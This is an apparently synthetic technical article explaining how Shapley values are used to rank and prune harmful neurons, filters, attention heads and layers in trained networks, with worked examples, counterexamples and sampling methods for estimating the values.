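# Removing Harmful Components from Neural Networks with Shapley Values

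## What is the Shapley value of a network component?

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among its participants. Applied to a trained neural network, it measures how much each part adds to a chosen score, such as accuracy, on average across many versions of the network with different parts switched off. Some parts have negative values, meaning the network scores lower on average with them than without them. By deleting such parts, researchers have improved finished models without retraining them. They have raised a multilingual model's accuracy in particular languages and made a gender classifier more accurate on the faces of Black women. Others shrink networks by cutting the parts with the lowest values first.

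### Components and how to switch them off

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights that training has adjusted. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off as a whole.

A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs one number. Networks for images mostly rely on convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image and produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The channel shows where a pattern, such as a vertical stripe, occurs. Deleting a filter deletes its channel, so researchers use the two words almost interchangeably, and some also call filters "neurons". Most language models are transformers, whose layers each contain several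 attention heads working in parallel. For each word of a text, a head computes how much weight to give to other words and mixes in information from them in those proportions.

Removing whole components is called structured pruning. As Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020) explain in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, it is useful in practice because it shrinks the tables of weights and immediately makes the network faster. Deleting scattered single weights leaves zeros in tables of the same size, which gives little speedup on ordinary hardware.

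To find out how a network does without a component, nobody has to cut anything out. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, worked with XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 attention heads, and multiplied the output of each head by a gate:

$$\text{layer output} = \sum_{h} G_h \cdot \text{Att}_h, \qquad G_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

The head works as usual when the gate is 1 and contributes nothing when it is 0. Researchers still use such masks. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroes the head's output in its experiments, which leaves the attention computation inside the head unchanged.

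In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) switched off a filter in an image classifier by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images, instead of at zero. The filter then carries no information about the current image, but later layers still receive signals of the average size they received in training. The choice between the mean and zero can affect the result. Suppose a filter outputs the same grid of fives for every image. Fixing it at its mean changes nothing, so its Shapley value is exactly zero, but replacing the fives with zeros may disrupt every later layer and make the filter look important.

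When a whole layer is removed, the signal needs another path through the network. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (Stier, Gianini et al., 2018) describes connections that carry the signal past the missing layer so that the rest of the network can still run. Whatever component is removed, the remaining weights normally stay fixed during these tests. Ghorbani and Zou point out that retraining the network for every combination of components would take far too much computation.

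### From coalitions to a single number

A coalition is the set of components left switched on in one test. A score function $v$, called the characteristic function in game theory, gives each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$. As the score, Held and Yang used accuracy on 512 examples in the language of interest, minus the accuracy with all heads off. The subtraction sets the empty coalition's score to zero and does not affect comparisons between coalitions.

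Researchers also choose which components take part in the game. Ancona and colleagues treat one layer at a time and leave the others whole, as do Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, so their empty coalition is a network with one layer disabled. Ghorbani and Zou put every filter into one game, arguing that a layer-by-layer calculation misses interactions between components in different layers. Values from the two kinds of game are not comparable.

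The marginal contribution of component $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in score when $i$ joins it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This number depends on which other components are on. A head may add a great deal to a nearly empty network and nothing to a full one in which another head already does the same work. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Imagine switching on all $n$ components one after another in some order, and noting how much the score changes when $i$ comes on. The Shapley value $\varphi_i$ is the mean of that change over all $n!$ orders:

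$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs through the orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same components before $i$, so the sum can run over coalitions instead:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

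$N$ is the set of all components, and $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which the components before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. The components in $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, and those after $i$ can be arranged in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways.

Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised the value, described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Here, "at random" means that every coalition size, from none of the other components to all of them, carries the same total weight, so a network with nearly everything switched off counts as much as one that is nearly complete.

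### A worked example

Take an imaginary classifier with three components, A, B and C, and measure its score in points of accuracy above chance. With everything off the score is 0. A alone reaches 30, B alone 20 and C alone 0. The pairs reach 45 (A and B), 15 (A and C) and 11 (B and C), and the complete network reaches 42. Three components can come on in six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
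|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 15 | −3 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 27 | −15 |
| B, A, C | 25 | 20 | −3 |
| B, C, A | 31 | 20 | −9 |
| C, A, B | 15 | 27 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 31 | 11 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **27** | **20** | **−5** |

In the top row, for instance, A raises the score from 0 to 30, B raises it to 45, and C lowers it to 42. The subset formula gives the same values. C's weights are 1/3 for joining the empty network, 1/6 for joining A alone, 1/6 for joining B alone, and 1/3 for joining both, so its value is 0 − 2.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −5.

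C is a negative component, meaning that its Shapley value is below zero on a score where higher is better. Removing C from the complete network raises the score by 3 points, from 42 to 45. The change in score from removing a single component from the complete network is that component's leave-one-out effect. For C, this effect differs in size from the Shapley value because it reflects only one coalition. Both measures indicate that C is harmful in this example, but they can conflict in general, so a negative Shapley value does not guarantee that removing a component will help.

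The leave-one-out effects also do not sum to the 42 points that the network could lose. Removing A lowers the score by 31 points, removing B lowers it by 27, and removing C raises it by 3, for a net loss of 55 points. With C on, A adds 31 points when B is also on but only 15 when B is off, and the leave-one-out test measures A only with B on.

C has no effect on its own, so its negative value must come from its interactions with A and B. In game theory, Harsanyi dividends measure such interactions. A group's dividend is its score minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it, including single components, which leaves only the effect of combining all its members. A and B score 45 together, but their separate scores add up to 50, so the pair's dividend is −5. The dividend is −15 for A and C, −9 for B and C, and +21 for all three together. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally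 among the group's members. C's share is therefore half of −15, half of −9 and a third of 21, which again adds up to −5.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads in the language models GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama with a shortened version of this sum that stops at pairs. In the three-component example, the shortened sum would give A 20, B 13 and C −12. The ranking stays the same, but C looks more than twice as harmful as it is because the shortened sum leaves out the +21 that the three produce together.

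A full calculation needs only eight coalitions for three components, but it would need $2^{144}$, a 44-digit number, for the 144 heads of XLM-R. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

### Four properties

The formula has four properties that make it attractive as a way of sharing out credit:

- Null player: a component that never changes the score, whatever else is on, gets zero.
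- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each component's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the complete network minus the score of the empty one.

The values in the table satisfy efficiency. Every row sums to 42 because each order leads from the empty network to the complete one, so the means also sum to 42. Ghorbani and Zou illustrate linearity with several hospitals that use the same medical model but are not allowed to share their patients' data. Each hospital can compute the components' values on its own patients, and anyone can then combine these values without seeing the patients' records.

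No other rule has all four properties. Stier and colleagues doubted that this result carries over to neural networks, since Shapley proved it for superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common always score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores. Accuracy doesn't meet that condition, and neither does the example above, where A and B score 45 together but 30 and 20 separately. But Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, had already proved the theorem for all games, including those in which adding a player lowers the score. The theorem doesn't establish whether an average over all coalitions is the right guide for deleting only a few components from a complete network.

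### What the sign means

Whether a negative value marks a component as harmful depends on the score. When the score is accuracy, the most harmful components have the most negative values. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy to look for the filters responsible for a gender classifier's unequal error rates. They measured it on photographs split equally among four groups defined by gender and race, then removed the filters with the most negative values.

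An attacker can alter an image imperceptibly so that a network assigns it to a class of the attacker's choosing. For such attacks, Ghorbani and Zou scored the network by the attacker's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images. A higher score means a worse network, so the filters to remove are those with the highest values. Because Shapley values are linear in the score, each filter's value is its contribution to the attacker's success minus its contribution to ordinary accuracy. A filter that the network needs for ordinary accuracy therefore ranks lower and is more likely to be kept.

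Loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, raises the same difficulty. Ancona and colleagues use loss as their score and reverse the subtraction, so a component's value is the average rise in loss when it is switched off. Useful components then have positive values, as they do with accuracy.

Some scores measure neither success nor failure. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* uses entropy, which reflects how varied a head's most strongly attended positions are over 500 mathematics problems. A low value means the head adds little variety, but it isn't evidence that the head makes the model's answers worse.

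### Origins

Shapley introduced the value in a 1953 paper. According to Roth's *Introduction to the Shapley Value*, he proposed that the worth of playing a game could be expressed as a number. Half a century later, neuroscientists and computer scientists began using the value to work out what each part of a brain or an artificial network does. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues computed it from experiments that disable several elements at once. In *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), the same group used it to understand artificial networks of up to 100 elements that steered simulated agents in search of food.

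Leon (2014), in *Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value*, used Shapley values for pruning and readjusted the network with an evolutionary search after each cut. The test problems were tiny, and according to Stier and colleagues, none needed more than four hidden neurons. Stier and colleagues started with 40 hidden neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits, and retrained briefly after each cut. Until about twelve neurons remained, the method of choosing which to remove hardly mattered, because the remaining neurons could compensate. Below that number, choosing by Shapley value preserved accuracy better than choosing at random or by weight size.

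Two 2020 papers applied the method to much larger networks without retraining them. Ghorbani and Zou estimated values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and presented deleting filters as a quick way to fix specific faults. Ancona and colleagues focused on compressing networks when little data is available, and argued that rankings should use signed values so that harmful components are removed first. In 2022, Held and Yang extended the approach to attention heads and used the sign to decide which to delete, removing every head whose estimated value was below zero by more than the margin of error.

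## Does a negative value mean that removing the component will help?

A negative Shapley value does not by itself mean that removing the component will help. The result of deleting one component from a working network depends on its leave-one-out effect, which the Shapley value only partly reflects.

Grouping the coalitions by size shows how large that part is. Write $m_i(s)$ for the average marginal contribution of component $i$ to coalitions of $s$ other components. Then

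$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n}\left[\, m_i(0) + m_i(1) + \dots + m_i(n-1) \,\right]$$

Only the last term, $m_i(n-1)$, concerns the complete network, and it equals the leave-one-out effect with the sign reversed. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, treat leave-one-out and the Shapley value as semivalues, a family of measures that differ only in the weight they give to each coalition size. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size, while the Shapley value spreads it evenly across sizes. For the 144 heads of XLM-R, the last term of the Shapley value therefore has less than 0.7% of the weight, and half the weight goes to coalitions with fewer than 72 other heads on. Truncated sampling, which the next section explains, in effect leaves the smallest coalitions out of the average, but a wide range of sizes remains.

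### When the sign is a safe guide

Suppose that each component adds a fixed amount $w_i$ to the score, whatever else is on:

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Every marginal contribution of component $i$ is then $w_i$, so its Shapley value is also $w_i$, and removing it from any network changes the score by $-w_i$. Deleting all the negative components gives the best network, because any other choice either keeps a component that subtracts from the score or lacks one that adds to it. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves the matching result for rankings, that adding players in order of Shapley value is optimal when contributions add up. The players in that work are training examples, and a coalition's score is the accuracy of a model trained on it. The theorem depends only on the score function,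 so it also holds for components.

Deleting components by the sign of their value also works under the weaker condition that each component's marginal contributions are either never negative (a helpful component) or never positive (a harmful one). Starting from any network, switching off a harmful component or switching on a helpful one cannot lower the score. Repeating these steps leads to the network that keeps only the helpful components, so no other network can score higher. The three-component example from the background meets this condition, since C contributes 0, −15, −9 or −3, while A and B always raise the score. Removing C therefore cannot lower the score in that example, even if A or B is missing.

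### Two ways to be misled

Now change one number in that example, so that the complete network scores 48 instead of 42.

| C joins | Weight | C adds (complete network at 42) | C adds (complete network at 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1/6 | −15 | −15 |
| B | 1/6 | −9 | −9 |
| A and B | 1/3 | −3 | +3 |
| **Shapley value** | | **−5** | **−3** |

C still has a negative Shapley value, but removing it now lowers the score from 48 to 45. The value is negative because, on average, the harm C does in networks that lack A or B outweighs its benefit in the network that has both, which is the only one anybody would use. A component might behave this way if it corrected errors that arise only when A and B work together.

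A negative value can also be right about each component and wrong about the group. Let A be essential, so that every coalition without it scores 0. A alone scores 40, A with D scores 45, A with E scores 45, and all three together score 42. D adds 5 points when it joins A, takes away 3 when it joins A and E, and makes no difference otherwise:

$$\varphi_D = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-3) = -\tfrac{1}{6} \approx -0.17$$

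E has the same value by symmetry. Removing either D or E raises the score from 42 to 45. But a rule that deletes every negative component removes both, which leaves only A and lowers the score from 42 to 40. D and E do the same useful job but interfere with each other, so the network scores highest with just one of them.

Leave-one-out testing leads to the same mistake, because it measures the effect of removing D only while E is still on. Adding the separate effects of removing D and E predicts a gain of 6 points. Recomputing the values after each deletion avoids the problem here. Once D is removed, E adds nothing to an empty network and 5 points to A, so its value becomes +2.5 and it is kept. Recomputing would not have prevented the removal of C, which was a mistake from the start. Measuring the score of the cut network before accepting a deletion would reveal both errors, but would require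 one more evaluation.

### What a ranking leaves out

Statisticians had the same difficulty when they used Shapley values to choose features, the input variables that a model should keep. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) argues from toy counterexamples that the properties that make the value attractive for sharing credit can work against selection. In a similar case, suppose that P scores 6 alone, Q 12 and R 18, and that any group scores only as much as its best member. The Shapley values are 2, 5 and 11, all positive, yet P and Q add nothing when R is present. Their values are positive only because the calculation includes networks without R, which nobody intends to use. So a positive value doesn't prove that a component is worth keeping, either.

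*Feature Importance* (2023) traces the objection to the axioms, which Shapley wrote for players in a cooperative game, and finds no clear reason why a variable's importance in a statistical model should depend on every submodel. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), Shapley values can assign nonzero importance to irrelevant variables, which undermines their use for variable selection.

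*MinShap* (2026) replaces the average of a feature's marginal contributions with their minimum to detect redundancy. For harmful components, the natural counterpart would be the maximum. If a component's largest marginal contribution is zero or below, deleting it cannot lower the score, whichever other components are also deleted. C passes this test when the complete network scores 42 but fails when it scores 48, and D fails because it can add 5. A large network has too many coalitions to check them all, and a sample may miss the one in which the component is useful.

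Knowing every player's Shapley value, but no coalition's score, is not always enough to tell which of two subsets scores higher. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for training examples. For any list of values and any two different subsets, neither of them empty or complete, there are two score functions that both produce those values but rank the subsets in opposite orders. In the worst case, then, no method that uses only the values can pick the higher-scoring subset more reliably than guessing.

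The underlying reason is that Shapley values discard most of the information in the scores. Twenty components have more than a million coalitions but only 20 Shapley values. Wang and colleagues base their proof on changes to the scores that leave every Shapley value unchanged. The simplest such change is to pick two components and add the same number to the score of every coalition that contains exactly one of them. The other components' marginal contributions stay the same. By symmetry, the values of the two chosen components must change by the same amount. By efficiency, those changes must sum to zero, because the empty and complete networks score the same as before. Both values therefore stay the same, even though the score after removing either component changes by the number added.

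D and E can serve as the pair. Suppose every coalition with exactly one of them scores 4 points less, so that A with D, and A with E, score 41 instead of 45. D's value is still −0.17, but removing D from the complete network now lowers the score by 1 point instead of raising it by 3, so the same negative value can occur whether removal helps or hurts.

This result covers every possible score function, including many that no real network would produce. Wang and colleagues also identify conditions under which the ranking is optimal. Under one condition, the players divide into a good group and a bad group, and replacing a bad player with a good one never lowers the score, whichever other players are present. If there are $k$ good players, the $k$ players with the highest Shapley values then form the best subset of size $k$.

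That guarantee compares only subsets of equal size, so a ranking can correctly show which component to remove if one must be removed, without showing that removing any would help. The example in which the complete network scores 48 meets the guarantee's condition, with A and B as the good group and C as the bad one. A and B are the best pair, as ranked, but removing C lowers the score from 48 to 45.

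The other condition covers every subset size. It requires the score to have the form

$$v(S) = f\!\left(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\right)$$

where $f$ never decreases. Each component contributes a fixed amount to a hidden total, and a higher total never means a lower score. Deletion by sign is safe here as well, since no component with a positive $w_i$ can ever lower the score and none with a negative $w_i$ can ever raise it.

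The last hidden layer of a two-class classifier fits this description exactly. For a given input, each neuron in that layer adds a fixed amount to the lead of one class over the other, and the answer is correct if the right class leads. Including a neuron that increases the right class's lead can therefore never turn a correct answer on that input into a wrong one. This guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy over many inputs, because the same neuron may increase the right class's lead on some inputs and reduce it on others.

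In experiments with logistic regression, a simple classifier, Wang and colleagues estimated Shapley values from 40,000 scored subsets and compared the training sets selected by these values with 50,000 random ones of each size. On clean data, the selected sets did only slightly better than the average random set, or worse, and fell well short of the best random set. When many labels were wrong, the selected sets came close to the best random set or beat it. A mislabelled example lowers performance in almost any training set, so its average effect is a fair guide to whether removing it will help. It is less clear that a trained network contains many components like that, since training has adjusted all of them to work together.

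Wang and colleagues check how closely the coalition scores follow the hidden-total form by fitting a function of that form to the scores they have already collected and measuring how much of the variation it misses. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, a small misfit was associated with good selection, but a large misfit did not predict whether selection would be good or bad. They are less confident about comparing misfits between different kinds of data. Researchers who estimate Shapley values for heads or filters also collect many coalition scores, so they could run the same check without testing the network again.

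A later guarantee by Chi and colleagues does not apply to deleting negative components, because it assumes that adding a player never lowers the score, which means no Shapley value is negative. It also assumes diminishing returns, so a player adds less as the coalition grows. Under these assumptions, the top $k$ players by Shapley value reach at least $(1-c)^2$ of the best score possible with $k$ players. The curvature $c$ is the largest share of its solo contribution that any player loses when everyone else is present. The guarantee is a quarter of the optimum at $c = 0.5$ and zero at $c = 1$, the value for P, Q and R.

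Chi and colleagues also computed the best possible order for adding training examples on eight datasets and compared it with the orders from existing methods, including Shapley values. The best existing method on each dataset fell between 8% and 24% short of the best possible order. On one dataset, the best existing method was adding examples in random order.

Adamczewski and colleagues tested rankings of network components directly in two layers of a small digit classifier. They found the best sets of one to five channels to remove and measured how much each ranking's choices overlapped with those sets, with 1 as a perfect match.

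| Ranking | Layer of 10 channels | Layer of 20 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.916 | 0.33 |
| Shapley, estimated from random orders | 0.918 | 0.372 |
| Shapley, exact | 0.944 | not computed |
| Best possible single ranking | 1 | 0.74 |

The Shapley ranking does slightly better in both layers, but in the larger one both methods reach only about half the overlap of the best possible ranking. When the task was to choose channels to keep, leave-one-out did slightly better than exact Shapley values in the smaller layer (0.702 against 0.688) but worse than estimated Shapley values in the larger one (0.332 against 0.452). Low overlap does not necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy, since different sets of channels may score almost equally well.

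Even the best possible ranking can fail to identify the best set of components to remove, because each larger set it selects must contain the smaller ones. Adamczewski and colleagues point out that channel 5 may be the best single channel to remove while channels 2 and 7 are the best pair, in which case no fixed order can produce both answers.

### Deletion by sign as a form of training

The counterexamples prove only that deleting every negative component can fail. Ancona and colleagues tried it on untrained networks with random weights and two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each. They computed each neuron's Shapley value from the average loss on 10,000 labelled training images, then deleted every neuron with a negative value and left the remaining weights unchanged.

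An untrained network classifies about 10% of images correctly when there are ten classes. After the deletions, the best of five networks reached 50.01% accuracy on the test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 23.25% on those of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A typical network may have gained less, but deleting thousands of interacting neurons based only on the sign of their Shapley values can clearly improve accuracy.

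The experiment also shows that an improvement can come from fitting the network to data. Before the pruning, the network held no information about digits. Afterwards it could recognise half of them, and everything it had gained came from the labelled images used to decide which of its 4,096 neurons to delete. Ancona and colleagues therefore describe the pruning as a form of optimisation. Deletion by sign uses labelled examples to choose which neurons to keep, much as ordinary training uses them to set the weights.

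Better accuracy after deletion is therefore not evidence that the deleted components were defective. A neuron with random weights has no learned function, so it cannot be defective, and its value is negative only relative to these images, these labels and the other random neurons. The same may be true of some negative components in a trained network, particularly when the score measures performance on a task or group of people that made up little of the training data.

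Deletion can also overfit to the examples used to compute the Shapley values. A pruned network's accuracy on those examples will tend to overstate the benefit of pruning, just as accuracy on training data overstates how well an ordinary model performs. Ancona and colleagues measured the gain on separate test images, so it did generalize. They had 10,000 examples for 4,096 choices about whether to keep or delete a component. The risk of overfitting is much greater with only a few hundred examples and thousands of filters.

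### Components that help some inputs and harm others

Ancona and colleagues favour signed values but acknowledge that earlier researchers had obtained better pruning results by ignoring the sign and ranking by absolute value. To explain this, they looked at individual inputs and found that the same neuron often had a large positive value on some and a large negative value on others. By linearity, the Shapley value for a whole dataset is the mean of the values for its examples, so the two can cancel. A component that matters greatly to a minority of inputs may therefore have a value near or below zero and be pruned early.

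Their remedy is to rank components by the mean of the per-example values plus twice the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those values spread:

$$\text{rank score}_i = \operatorname{mean}(\varphi_i) + 2 \cdot \operatorname{sd}(\varphi_i)$$

The components with the lowest rank scores go first. Three imaginary ones illustrate the effect, with positive values meaning that the component helps:

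| Component | Values on individual inputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 sd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | +10 on 10% of inputs, −2 on the rest | −0.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| G | −0.4 on half, −0.6 on half | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| H | −10 on 10% of inputs, 0 on the rest | −1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Deleting by sign would remove all three, and ranking by the mean would remove F before G. Under the new rule, only G has a negative rank score, because only G is consistently harmful. The rule keeps F, which a tenth of inputs depend on. Ancona and colleagues found that this ranking gave significantly better results than the plain mean, and used it in all their later pruning experiments.

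The rule keeps H even though H never helps on any input, because scattered harm raises the standard deviation just as scattered benefit does. The rule is therefore a cautious choice for shrinking a network, where the aim is to avoid damage, but a poor one for finding a component that, like H, causes failures on a small group of inputs.

The rule also scores each component separately, so it cannot account for D and E being substitutes. Tian and colleagues address the same problem of cancelling averages, but let each choice depend on the earlier ones. They compute a separate Shapley value for every validation example, which takes almost no extra time because accuracy is already an average over examples. They then select players one at a time, giving a contribution more weight on validation examples that have less support from the players already chosen. Their method selected better training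 sets than ordinary Shapley rankings at every size they tried, including on data where the ordinary ranking did no better than chance. Their players were all training examples, so the gain for heads, filters or neurons has not been measured.

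## How are harmful components found without trying every combination?

Scoring all $2^{144}$ coalitions of XLM-R's heads would take about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years at a billion scores per second, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions. Estimates are enough for deletion, which only requires identifying the components with the lowest values, or those with values below zero. The fastest methods stop testing a component once they have determined whether it belongs to that group.

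### Sampling random orders

Averaging a component's marginal contributions over a random sample of orders gives an estimate of its Shapley value. In practice, the procedure usually starts with the complete network and works backwards:

1. Score the complete network.
2. Put the components in a random order and switch them off one at a time, scoring the network after each step.
3. Record each drop in the score as one sample of the marginal contribution of the component just switched off. A rise counts as a negative contribution.
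4. Repeat with new random orders and average the samples for each component.

Each pass gives one sample for every component. It needs only one new score per component, because the score after one removal is also the score before the next.

In the background's example with components A, B and C, the complete network scores 42. Switching off C, then B, then A changes the score to 45, 30 and 0. Each drop in score is one sample of a component's contribution, so this pass gives −3 for C, 15 for B and 30 for A. A second pass that switches off B, then A, then C gives 27 for B, 15 for A and 0 for C. After two passes the estimate for C is −1.5, which has the right sign but is far from the true value of −5. C's contributions have a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the six orders, so the typical error falls to 0.54 points after 100 passes. Halving it to 0.27 takes four times as many passes,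 or 400.

The number of passes needed depends on what the values are for. Adamczewski and colleagues used five to ten orders per layer to compress image classifiers, but they retrained the networks afterwards, which can make up for some bad choices. Establishing that a value near zero is really negative takes far more passes.

### Regression and surrogate models

Regression uses each scored coalition to estimate every component's value at once. It fits a model that predicts a coalition's score by adding up one number for each component that is on. With suitable weights on the coalitions, fitting the model to all of them gives the exact Shapley values, and fitting it to a sample approximates them. The weights are largest for very small and nearly complete coalitions. In a layer of ten channels, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. Adamczewski and colleagues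 used 1,000 to 5,000 coalitions. They found that regression can give estimates after fewer runs of the network than sampling orders can, but is sometimes numerically unstable and makes it harder to tell when to stop.

A surrogate model is a small network trained to predict the score of any coalition, so that most coalitions never have to be run. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) treated the 32 layers of the language model LLaMA-2-7B as components. They ran 8,000 coalitions on ten short texts, trained the surrogate on the results in under a minute, and used it to score 80,000 more. The whole process took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The paper gives two figures for the time without a surrogate, 160 hours and 320 hours. For new coalitions of 18 to 30 layers, the sizes it was trained on, the surrogate explained about 94% of the variation in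 scores. That fell to 25% in a test where three of the five sizes were below this range, at 12, 14 and 16 layers.

### Stopping a pass early

Many of the networks scored in a full pass are too damaged to be informative. Ghorbani and Zou found that switching off a random tenth of the filters broke Inception-v3, and after that, removing another filter changes almost nothing. They therefore end each pass once accuracy falls below a threshold and record a contribution of zero for every filter still on. In Inception-v3, this avoids more than 90% of the scoring. The result still approximates the ordinary Shapley value because the skipped contributions are close to zero.

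Held and Yang truncate by size instead, which saves them from choosing an accuracy threshold for each dataset. They end a pass when fewer than half the heads remain, even if the network still works. This changes the quantity being estimated. With $m_i(s)$ again standing for the average marginal contribution of component $i$ to coalitions of $s$ other components, the estimate now approaches

$$\tau_i = \frac{2}{n}\left[\, m_i(n/2) + \dots + m_i(n-1) \,\right]$$

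For 144 heads, this average covers only coalitions of 72 to 143 other heads. Counting the skipped contributions as zeros would halve every value but leave the signs and the ranking unchanged. Either way, the values no longer add up to the score of the complete network.

The truncated average may suit deletion better than the full one. Held and Yang never removed more than 18 heads for any language, leaving at least 126, so how a head behaves alongside only 20 others matters little when deciding which to remove. In the three-component examples from the previous section, truncating at half leaves only the last term, which is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed. In the example where the complete network scores 48, C's value changes from −3 to +3 because the small coalitions no longer count, and a rule based on the sign would correctly keep it. But D and E, which can substitute for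 each other, would each get −3, so the rule would still delete both and lower the score.

Held and Yang compared their ranking, which used truncated sampling, with one from plain sampling by removing heads in ranked order and measuring accuracy on a language-understanding task. The largest gap came with 44% of the heads left, when accuracy was 15.1 points higher with their ranking. The average gap over all network sizes was 1.6 points. Their method also used adaptive sampling, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from truncation and how much from more precise estimates.

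Ding and colleagues tested the choice of coalition sizes more directly. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. After they removed nine layers from LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity was 24.6 if they had ranked the layers using coalitions of 18 to 30 layers, and 60.0 if they had used coalitions drawn without regard to size. Replacing some larger coalitions with smaller ones also made the results worse when they removed many layers. This supports sampling networks close in size to the one that will be used, at least for ranking whole layers.

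Limiting the average to small removals does not necessarily improve it. In their overlap test, Adamczewski and colleagues also tried a partial Shapley value that removes at most three channels at a time. It scored 0.878 in the layer of 10 channels, below both leave-one-out and the exact Shapley value. In the layer of 20, it scored 0.364, between leave-one-out and ordinary sampling.

### When to stop testing a component

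Plain sampling spends as much effort on components whose role is already clear as on doubtful ones. Adaptive sampling keeps a confidence interval around each component's estimated contribution and stops testing a component once the interval is enough to decide whether that component is harmful. Later passes still switch the component off in its turn, but they can skip the scores needed only to estimate its contribution.

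Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 filters with the highest Shapley values, so they kept sampling a filter only while the 100th-highest estimate lay inside that filter's confidence interval, with a tolerance of 0.0001. The same rule can find harmful filters if the sign of the score is reversed so that they rank highest. In a test on SqueezeNet, a smaller network that they trained to classify gender, the rule needed only 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling required. However, it ranks filters without determining whether their values are negative, so if only 20 filters were harmful, the 100 lowest would include 80 that were not.

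In their 2022 preprint, Held and Yang stop testing a head once the lower bound of its interval is above zero, which means the head is probably not harmful. They delete a head only if the upper bound is below zero, so they keep heads they are unsure about. The version published in 2023 uses the same rule for deletion but also stops testing a head once it is probably harmful. Both versions determine the number of deletions automatically.

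The drawback is that this rule needs precise estimates near zero, where many heads' values lie. It might never settle a head whose true value is zero, so the sampling also needs an upper limit. Ghorbani and Zou's cut-off causes less trouble because most filters have values near zero, well below the 100th-highest.

### How many samples a decision takes

Both methods calculate their intervals with an empirical Bernstein bound, a type of guarantee for which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave improved constants. Held and Yang use this form:

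$$|\hat{\mu} - \mu| \le \sigma_t \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R \ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of $t$ sampled contributions, $\mu$ is the true value, $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the samples, and $R$ is the range of possible contributions. The inequality holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The first term resembles an ordinary margin of error, and the second allows for rare, large contributions that the sample may have missed.

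Held and Yang set $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which they treat as 95% confidence on each side. Suppose a head has an estimated value of −0.005, or half a percentage point of accuracy, and its samples have a standard deviation of 0.02. Since $\ln 30 \approx 3.40$, the bound develops as follows if the estimate stays the same:

| Samples | First term | Second term | Upper bound on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
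| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.1020 | +0.1023 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0102 | +0.0069 |
| 2,600 | 0.0010 | 0.0039 | −0.00005 |

The head therefore needs about 2,600 samples before the rule allows its deletion. A head with an estimated value of −0.001 and the same spread would need about 17,000.

Most of the 2,600 samples are needed to guard against extreme contributions, and the second term makes up almost 80% of the margin at that point. An ordinary 95% interval based on the normal distribution would exclude zero after about 60 samples, but it could mislead if a head occasionally had a very large effect. For the same reason, the number of samples required depends on the assumed range of contributions. Strictly, a change in accuracy can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, and using that range of 2 would raise the requirement to about 4,800 samples. If contributions could be shown to stay within a range of 0.1,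 about 420 would be enough.

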